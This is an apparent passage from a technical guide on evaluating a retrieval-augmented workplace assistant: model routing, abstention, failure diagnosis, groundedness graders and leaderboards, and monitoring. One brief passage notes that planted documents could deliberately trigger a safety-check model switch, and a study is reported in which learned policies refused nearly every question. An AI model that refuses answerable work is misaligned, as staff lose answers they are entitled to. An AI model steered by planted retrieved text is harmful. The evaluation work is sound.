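| Random 70% to the cheap model | 79.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% | $3.70 |
| Every insufficient case to the strong model | 78.8% | 10.7% | 10.5% | $3.70 |
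| Decline insufficient cases, cheap model for the rest | 78.2% | 6.8% | 15.0% | $0.85 |

The random mix saves 63% of the fees and lowers accuracy by 2.4 points, but it raises the number of wrong answers from 79 to 145. A company that measures only accuracy would miss 42 of the 66 extra errors. These are on questions with insufficient passages, where the cheap model invents an answer and the strong model would have declined to give one.

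Sending every insufficient case to the strong model prevents those 42 errors for the same fees. It also lowers accuracy slightly, because the strong model can't correctly answer half of the 300 questions it now receives. A team that chose by accuracy would pick the random mix. With a penalty of four points for each wrong answer, the random mix scores 0.21 and the evidence-based router scores 0.36.

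If the system detects that the passages are insufficient, though, it doesn't need to call either model. Declining those questions and sending the rest to the cheap model produces fewer errors than using the strong model alone, and costs less than a tenth as much.

All of this assumes a perfect check for sufficient context, which doesn't exist. Suppose the check is right 93% of the time, whether or not the passages are sufficient. The third policy barely changes, with 78.8% right and 11.0% wrong. The fourth falls to 72.7% right, with 7.1% wrong, because it declines about 60 questions that had sufficient passages. Mistakes in the check therefore matter less when the system sends doubtful questions to the strong model than when it declines them.

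The check costs money too, and having the strong model perform it on every question will use up most of the savings. The example also assumes that the check's mistakes are unrelated to how hard a question is, and that the models never answer correctly without sufficient passages, though real models sometimes do.

### Learning several decisions at once

A developer can train one component to choose how many passages to fetch, how strictly to answer from them and whether to answer at all. Nunepalli (2026) tried this with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. (An SLO, or service-level objective, is a target for something like cost or error rate.) For each question, the component could fetch 2, 5 or 10 passages and answer strictly from them, fetch 5 and answer more freely, or refuse without searching.

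Nunepalli ran every option on each training question and scored the results. Right answers and correct refusals raised the score, while wrong answers and the amount of text used lowered it. One version of the score gave more weight to quality, and the other to using less text. One training method taught the component to predict the best option for each question. A weighted method gave more importance to questions where the best option scored clearly higher than the second best.

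The table shows the results on 200 test questions, some of which had no answer. The best fixed option was to fetch two passages and answer strictly for every question.

| Emphasis | Training | Accuracy | Refused | Word pieces used | Score | Best fixed option's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Plain | 27.5% | 29.5% | 359 | −0.029 | −0.042 |
| Quality | Weighted | 29.0% | 18.5% | 833 | −0.135 | −0.024 |
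| Cost | Plain | 1.5% | 95.5% | 23 | −0.364 | −0.017 |
| Cost | Weighted | 0% | 100% | 11 | −0.380 | −0.032 |

Only one of the four learned policies beat the fixed option, with an accuracy of 27.5% against 25.0%. That is a difference of five questions, and Nunepalli gives no margin of error. The policy weighted for quality mostly chose the expensive options. It found relevant text more often, but the benefit did not justify the cost of the extra text.

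Both cost-focused policies refused nearly everything. Nunepalli attributes this to a score that made refusing too attractive, but always refusing scored −0.380, far worse than the −0.032 for always fetching two passages. The score therefore favoured answering, but training failed to teach the policies to do so.

The training labels are a more likely cause. Refusing is the cheapest way to handle a question that has no answer or that the model would get wrong, so it may well have been the most common label. If so, a classifier that can't tell questions apart will always predict refusal, like Garg and Sagtani's routers that always chose the smallest model. Weighting may not have helped because, on an answerable question, the second-best option often differs from the best only in the number of passages. The weight then reflects the small cost of a few extra passages, not the large loss from refusing.

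Reported savings can hide a collapse like this. In *Lightweight Query Routing for Adaptive RAG* (2026), sending every question to the retrieval method that uses the least text reduced the text used by 60.0%. But its macro-F1, which averages how well a classifier recognises each type of question, was only 0.231 out of 1. Before using a learned policy, the company should compare it with each fixed option and count how many answerable questions it refuses.

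### When retrieved text changes the model

Text that the user never typed can cause a safety check to replace the model a router has picked. Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 cover memory, files, search results and content from connectors, which link Claude to other services.

Suppose the company's strong model is Opus 5.5, and an employee asks whom to tell about a lost laptop. The retriever returns the right passage, along with a page from the security team's manual on penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). If the cybersecurity check flags that page, Opus 4.8 will answer instead, or the request will fail if the developer hasn't set up a fallback. A router that received only the employee's harmless question could not have predicted either outcome.

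Changing the retriever or editing a document can therefore change which model answers, even if nobody has touched the router. Someone who can add documents might also be able to cause a switch deliberately. In Anthropic's apps, switching back to the original model may not help, because the same safeguards can cause another fallback while the original request is still in the conversation. To find the cause, the company has to log the retrieved passages and the name of the model that answered, then rerun the question with a different passage removed each time.

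## Testing the whole system

The company has so far tested its retriever, models and router separately, but its staff depend on the assistant's final answers. To test those answers, the company has to run real questions through the complete assistant, with the same documents, settings and safety checks it will have when staff use it.

### Building the question set

The best test questions are those staff have already asked, for instance in emails to the personnel office. A random sample of these, with typing errors left in, gives a fair estimate of how often the assistant will answer incorrectly in use. Complaints would give a biased estimate because they leave out most of the right answers and the wrong ones that nobody noticed.

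Public benchmarks are often much harder than real use. For their test of parametric memory, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflected users' interests, then kept only those that five open models all got wrong. This selection helps to separate strong models, but the resulting failure rate can't be used to predict how often they will fail in real use. The company can keep a set of hard questions for comparing versions of its assistant, as long as it reports those results separately.

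About one in ten staff questions has no answer in the documents, so a random sample of 400 would include only about 40 such questions. The company can add more by writing questions about policies it doesn't have, but it then has to adjust the error rate for the extra ones. Suppose the test set has 400 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, and the assistant gives wrong answers to 3% of the first group and 20% of the second. The raw error rate is 32 out of 500, or 6.4%. In real use, the rate would be 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7%.

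Each question also needs a reference answer, with the date and version of the policy behind it. For their search test, Cheng and colleagues had three people check every question and kept only those whose answers all three considered correct, unique and unlikely to change. The company can't leave out questions whose answers change, so someone has to review the reference answers whenever a policy changes. The company should also withhold some of the questions from the developers, or they will end up tuning the assistant to the test.

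### Recording and grading

For every answer, the system should log the passages in the order the model received them, the version of each document, the cost, and the model named in the response. Without the passages, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from a failed search or from the model misreading a policy.

It is also worth running both models on every test question with the same passages, even though the router would call only one. This makes routing errors much easier to identify and costs $5.50 for 500 questions at the company's prices.

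Graders then mark each answer as right, wrong or declined, and separately note whether the passages support it. These marks are enough to calculate the penalty score used earlier. Two people should grade some of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. If they often disagree, the grading instructions need revising before anyone automates the grading.

### Finding the cause of each failure

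Suppose the graders mark 40 of the 500 answers wrong. A reviewer can take each one through these checks in order, stopping at the first that applies:

| Check | Cause | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer or the grade is wrong | Grading | 4 |
| The documents don't contain the answer | Abstention | 6 |
| The documents contain the answer, but the retrieved passages don't | Retrieval | 14 |
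| The passages are sufficient, and the other model answers correctly | Routing | 9 |
| The passages are sufficient, and neither model answers correctly | Answering | 7 |

The assistant should also have declined the 14 questions on which retrieval failed, which raises the number of times it invented or guessed an answer from six to 20. The reviewer can estimate how much better retrieval would help by adding the missing passages by hand and running those 14 questions again. If ten of the new answers are right, better retrieval alone would fix about ten of the 40 failures.

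Not all nine routing failures are faults. A router that weighs accuracy against cost is designed to accept some errors from the cheaper model. The other model may also have answered correctly by chance, so the reviewer should run it several times on each of these questions before attributing the failure to the router.

Questions that the assistant wrongly declined need a similar review. If the assistant answers once someone supplies the right passage, the search failed. If it still declines, the model or its instructions are too cautious.

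Some causes also produce recognisable patterns:

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The answer switches between 22 and 25 days when someone rewords the question | An old policy is still in the index | Compare the dates of the retrieved passages |
| The search works only with the document's own wording | Vocabulary mismatch | Search by keywords and by embeddings separately |
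| The quotation is genuine, but the rule applies to other staff | The passage has lost its heading | Open the document at that passage |
| The answer covers only part of the question | A passage is missing, or the model overlooked it | List the facts needed and look for each one |
| The assistant answers questions about policies that don't exist | Weak abstention | Remove the relevant documents and ask again |
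| The answer is right, but the cited page doesn't contain it | The model answered from memory, or attached the wrong link | Change the figure in a test copy |
| One model receives nearly every question | Router collapse | Count the questions sent to each model |
| Repeating a question brings a refusal or a much weaker answer | A fallback, or a retry without one | Read the model name in each response |
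| Errors rise although the company has changed nothing | The provider has updated a model, or policies have gone out of date | Rerun old questions with their original passages |
| The grader rejects answers that staff accept | An outdated reference answer or a poor grader | Have a person regrade a sample |

### How automated graders measure groundedness

Grading by hand is slow, so many teams give part of the job to a language model. RAGAS, a widely used framework, has a model split each answer into separate claims and check each claim against the retrieved passages. The score, which RAGAS calls faithfulness, is the share of claims that the passages support. If an answer about carrying over leave makes four claims and the passages support three, it scores 0.75. A stricter grader would fail the whole answer because one claim is unsupported.

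Like the citation measures, this score doesn't measure whether an answer is true. It also doesn't penalise an answer for leaving out an important condition, because the grader checks only the claims the answer makes. In *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, Mehta, Ojo and Curry criticise RAGAS for not rigorously checking whether answers are correct. They prefer RAGChecker, which also measures how well the retriever performs and how sensitive the model is to irrelevant text.

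A cheaper method uses embeddings to compare the system's answer with a reference answer. Mehta and colleagues found that such measures, including BERTScore, did best overall on synthetic examples but failed badly when a number changed or a sentence was negated. They are therefore a poor choice for checking answers about leave policies, which are full of numbers.

RAGTruth is a dataset for testing the graders. It contains 17,790 answers from six models, in which people marked the exact words that the source didn't support. They also recorded whether each error contradicted the source or had no basis in it, and whether it was obvious or subtle.

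FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, tests whether models can write long answers that stay within a supplied document. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has 1,719 tasks, with inputs of up to 32,000 word pieces. In the original version, three models from different companies graded each response in two steps. They first judged whether it properly addressed the request, and then whether the document supported it. The first step prevents a model from scoring well with an evasive reply that contains almost nothing to check.

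### The FACTS and Vectara leaderboards

Cheng and colleagues published results for the second version of FACTS Grounding in December 2025. These are six of the 15 models:

| Model | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | ±2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | ±2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | ±2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | ±3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | ±2.3 |

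Some newer models were less well grounded than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was 13 points more accurate from memory and 20 points more accurate with a search tool. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

Changing the judge models can also change the scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the original version with 83.6%, well above the best score in the table. Both versions use the same tasks, but the second has new judge models, so stricter grading probably explains much of the difference. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable.

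The other well-known leaderboard belongs to Vectara, which sells RAG software. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, write in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that the company developed it because many customers worried about hallucinations. Vectara benefits from the attention and also supplies the grader, a small detection model called HHEM. Google also has a stake in its leaderboard, since its models compete there.

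Models on Vectara's leaderboard summarise articles, and HHEM checks whether each summary contains anything the article doesn't support. Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* reports that Vectara expanded the set from 1,000 articles to over 7,700 because the top models' scores had become similar. The newer set includes texts on law, medicine and finance.

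CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* reports that in May 2026, 9.8% of summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5 contained a hallucination, compared with 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, had the lowest rate. AI CERTS's *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone* describes an earlier snapshot in which the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%.

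One possible reason is that smaller models stay closer to the article's wording. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying the article, and the leaderboard doesn't measure the quality of the summaries. The company shouldn't assume that its strong model is its better grounded one.

Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the FACTS tasks but only 13.6% of Vectara's. The FACTS tasks require long responses and include questions, summaries and rewriting, while Vectara's are all concise summaries. As with Google's AI Overviews, longer answers are less likely to be fully supported. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being supported, all the claims in a five-claim answer will be supported 90% of the time, but in a 20-claim answer only 67% of the time. The eligibility check may also add some failures, and the two leaderboards use different graders. Neither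 rate estimates how often the company's assistant will be wrong, because both tests supply the document and neither checks whether the document is true.

### How well graders agree with people

Tamber and colleagues compared automated graders with human labels on four sets of summaries. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a grader's accuracy on grounded summaries and on ungrounded ones, so guessing scores 50%.

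| Grader | Average of four sets | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o with the RAGAS prompt | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o with the FACTS prompt | 76.6% | 65.9% |
| o3-mini with marked examples (FaithJudge) | Not tested | 84.0% |

FaithBench, one of the four sets, was made deliberately hard by using articles whose summaries detectors had often disagreed about. HHEM was one of those detectors, so its score on this set is probably unfairly low. The set includes summaries from ten models, which form 45 pairs. Vectara's leaderboard ranked 16 of those pairs in the opposite order to the human labels, while FaithJudge reversed six. Tamber and colleagues deserve credit for publishing such weak results for their own company's detector.

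FaithJudge does better because it shows the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the errors. This would be impractical for new questions, but a company reuses its test questions, so people need to mark several answers to each question only once. The judge can then use those answers as examples whenever the company tests a new version. FaithJudge still missed 19% of the summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13% of the consistent ones.

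In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found similar weaknesses in question answering. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations caught. On HaluEval, whose false answers a model was told to write, a detector trained on labelled examples scored 0.996. On three sets of naturally occurring hallucinations, no detector reached 0.7. A vendor who reports near-perfect detection may have tested the detector on deliberately generated errors.

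Long documents made detection harder. On TRIVIA+, the researchers' own dataset, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge scored 0.712 when the context was under 1,000 characters and 0.621 when it was over 5,000. Even after two rounds of training, individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time.

A grader that catches most errors can still greatly overstate the error rate. The Claude judge caught 82% of the ungrounded answers in TRIVIA+, but its other results imply that it also flagged about 29% of the grounded ones. If the company used it on 1,000 answers, 50 of them ungrounded, it would flag 41 of those 50 and about 276 of the other 950. The apparent hallucination rate would be 32% instead of 5%, and only about one flag in eight would be correct.

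The company's false alarm rate would probably be lower, because TRIVIA+ favours answers that looked likely to be wrong. In any case, the company can correct for the judge's errors after measuring them on answers that people have marked:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false alarm rate}}{\text{share of errors caught}-\text{false alarm rate}}$$

Here, that gives (0.317 − 0.29) / (0.82 − 0.29), or about 5%. If the false alarm rate were 27% instead of 29%, the same calculation would give 8.5%, so the correction depends on accurate hand marking.

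A grader may also work for one of the company's models and not the other. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tested a method that needs little computation on 5,767 RAGTruth answers from six models released in 2023. The method links each sentence of an answer to passages with similar embeddings and treats unlinked sentences as a sign of hallucination. The share of answers containing hallucinations ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. The three Llama models' hallucinated answers had slightly weaker links to the passages than their other answers, as expected, but those of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B had stronger links. GPT-4's false answer about cleaning a laptop keyboard got a perfect score because it closely followed the wording of the passages.

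The reversal is less certain than it looks because Shen measured it on a test portion with only 146 GPT-4 answers, of which about six would be hallucinated at the overall rate. The method also performed close to chance overall. The reversal is still a good reason to check any grader separately on answers from the cheap model and the strong one.

All these judges are well behind current models, so a new one may do better. The company can check by comparing the new judge's marks with people's marks on a few hundred answers.

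### Biased judges and wrong reference answers

A judge might favour its own answers or those of related models. Tamber and colleagues tested this by having o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash each rank a group of models. o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first. Gemini ranked o3-mini first, counting 29 hallucinated responses from o3-mini and 31 from itself. This is weak evidence against bias, but three judges are too few to rule it out.

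Two models from one company may also misread the same sentence in the same way, so the judge approves the error. Before using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge in their parametric test, Cheng and colleagues checked that a panel with models from OpenAI and xAI gave the same rankings. The company could do a similar check on a sample of its answers.

Letting a model write the reference labels distorts the score more. Chen and colleagues gave their Claude judge a few worked examples and measured its F1 against two sets of labels for the same answers. It scored 0.929 against labels written by a language model, which mostly reflects agreement between the two models, and 0.692 against labels checked by people.

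Wrong reference answers can also make a good assistant look bad. Suppose ten of the 500 reference answers are wrong and the assistant's true error rate is 3%. The assistant makes about 15 errors on the other 490 questions, and the grader also rejects nearly all its answers to those ten, so the measured error rate is about 5%. If the wrong references come from the superseded handbook, the grader will also mark "22 days" as correct when any version of the assistant still gives that answer.

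### Sampling error

Even with perfect grading, a small test gives only a rough estimate. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* answers, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 15 of 500 answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 3% with a margin of about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be between 1.5% and 4.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Asking the same 500 questions four times doesn't halve it, because the repeats add no information about questions outside the set.

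Running two versions on the same questions makes it easier to detect a difference between them. Suppose a new version corrects 13 of the old one's errors and makes three new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. The company can be fairly confident that the new version is better, even if the margins of error for the two error rates overlap.

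### Testing the mixture that users get

Suppose the company has improved its documents, and the strong model is now wrong on 4% of questions and the cheap one on 10%. If 70% of questions go to the cheap model and the router chooses no better than chance, the error rate for users is

$$0.7\times10\%+0.3\times4\%=8.2\%$$

A test of the strong model alone would report 4%, less than half the rate that staff experience.

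The 8.2% is also the random-mix baseline, which any router should beat at the same cost. The company can calculate it from both models' answers to the 500 test questions, which it already has, without sending any questions at random. Suppose both models got 12 questions wrong, only the cheap one got another 38 wrong, and only the strong one got another eight wrong. A random mix would make 12 + 0.7 × 38 + 0.3 × 8 = 41 errors on average, and between about 35 and 47 in 95% of draws. A router that makes 32 errors therefore passes the test, but one that makes 38 may just have been lucky.

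The comparison should use actual bills. If the router costs more than the 70–30 mix, the baseline should send a larger share of queries to the strong model until the costs match. If the router doesn't beat the baseline at equal cost, the company can replace it with a single model or a fixed rule.

### What to watch after launch

The share of questions that goes to each model affects cost and accuracy. If the cheap model's share rises from 70% to 90%, the error rate of a random mix rises from 8.2% to 9.4%. If it falls to 50%, the error rate falls to 7%, but model fees rise from $3.70 to $5.50 per 1,000 questions. Either change could come from a fault in the router or from staff asking about something new, so someone should read a sample of the questions before changing the settings.

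A change in the abstention rate is harder to interpret. A sudden rise may mean that the index is offline, or that staff are asking about a policy nobody has written. A fall may mean that retrieval has improved, or that an updated model now answers questions it should decline. If the assistant normally declines 15% of 1,000 questions a week, chance alone can also move the weekly rate to anywhere from about 13% to 17%.

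The company should also track the age of the documents behind its answers, weighted by how often the assistant uses them, because one outdated leave policy can do more damage than 50 old memos that nobody asks about. An alert when a frequently used document passes its review date would help, as would a search for old copies whenever a policy changes.

Providers can update a model without changing its name, so the company should request a fixed version where possible. It should send its weekly test questions, along with saved passages, to both models, and repeat the test after any announced update. If the answers get worse with the same passages, the retriever can't be the cause. A second run with live retrieval tests the rest of the system.

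A fixed set of test questions gradually stops resembling what staff ask, so a person should also grade about 50 randomly chosen live answers a week. Ten weeks of grading gives 500 answers, enough to estimate a 3% error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points.

If the automated grader is a rented model, its provider may update it too, which can change the assistant's score even when the assistant hasn't changed. The company should keep a few hundred old answers with human marks and have the grader mark them again each month.
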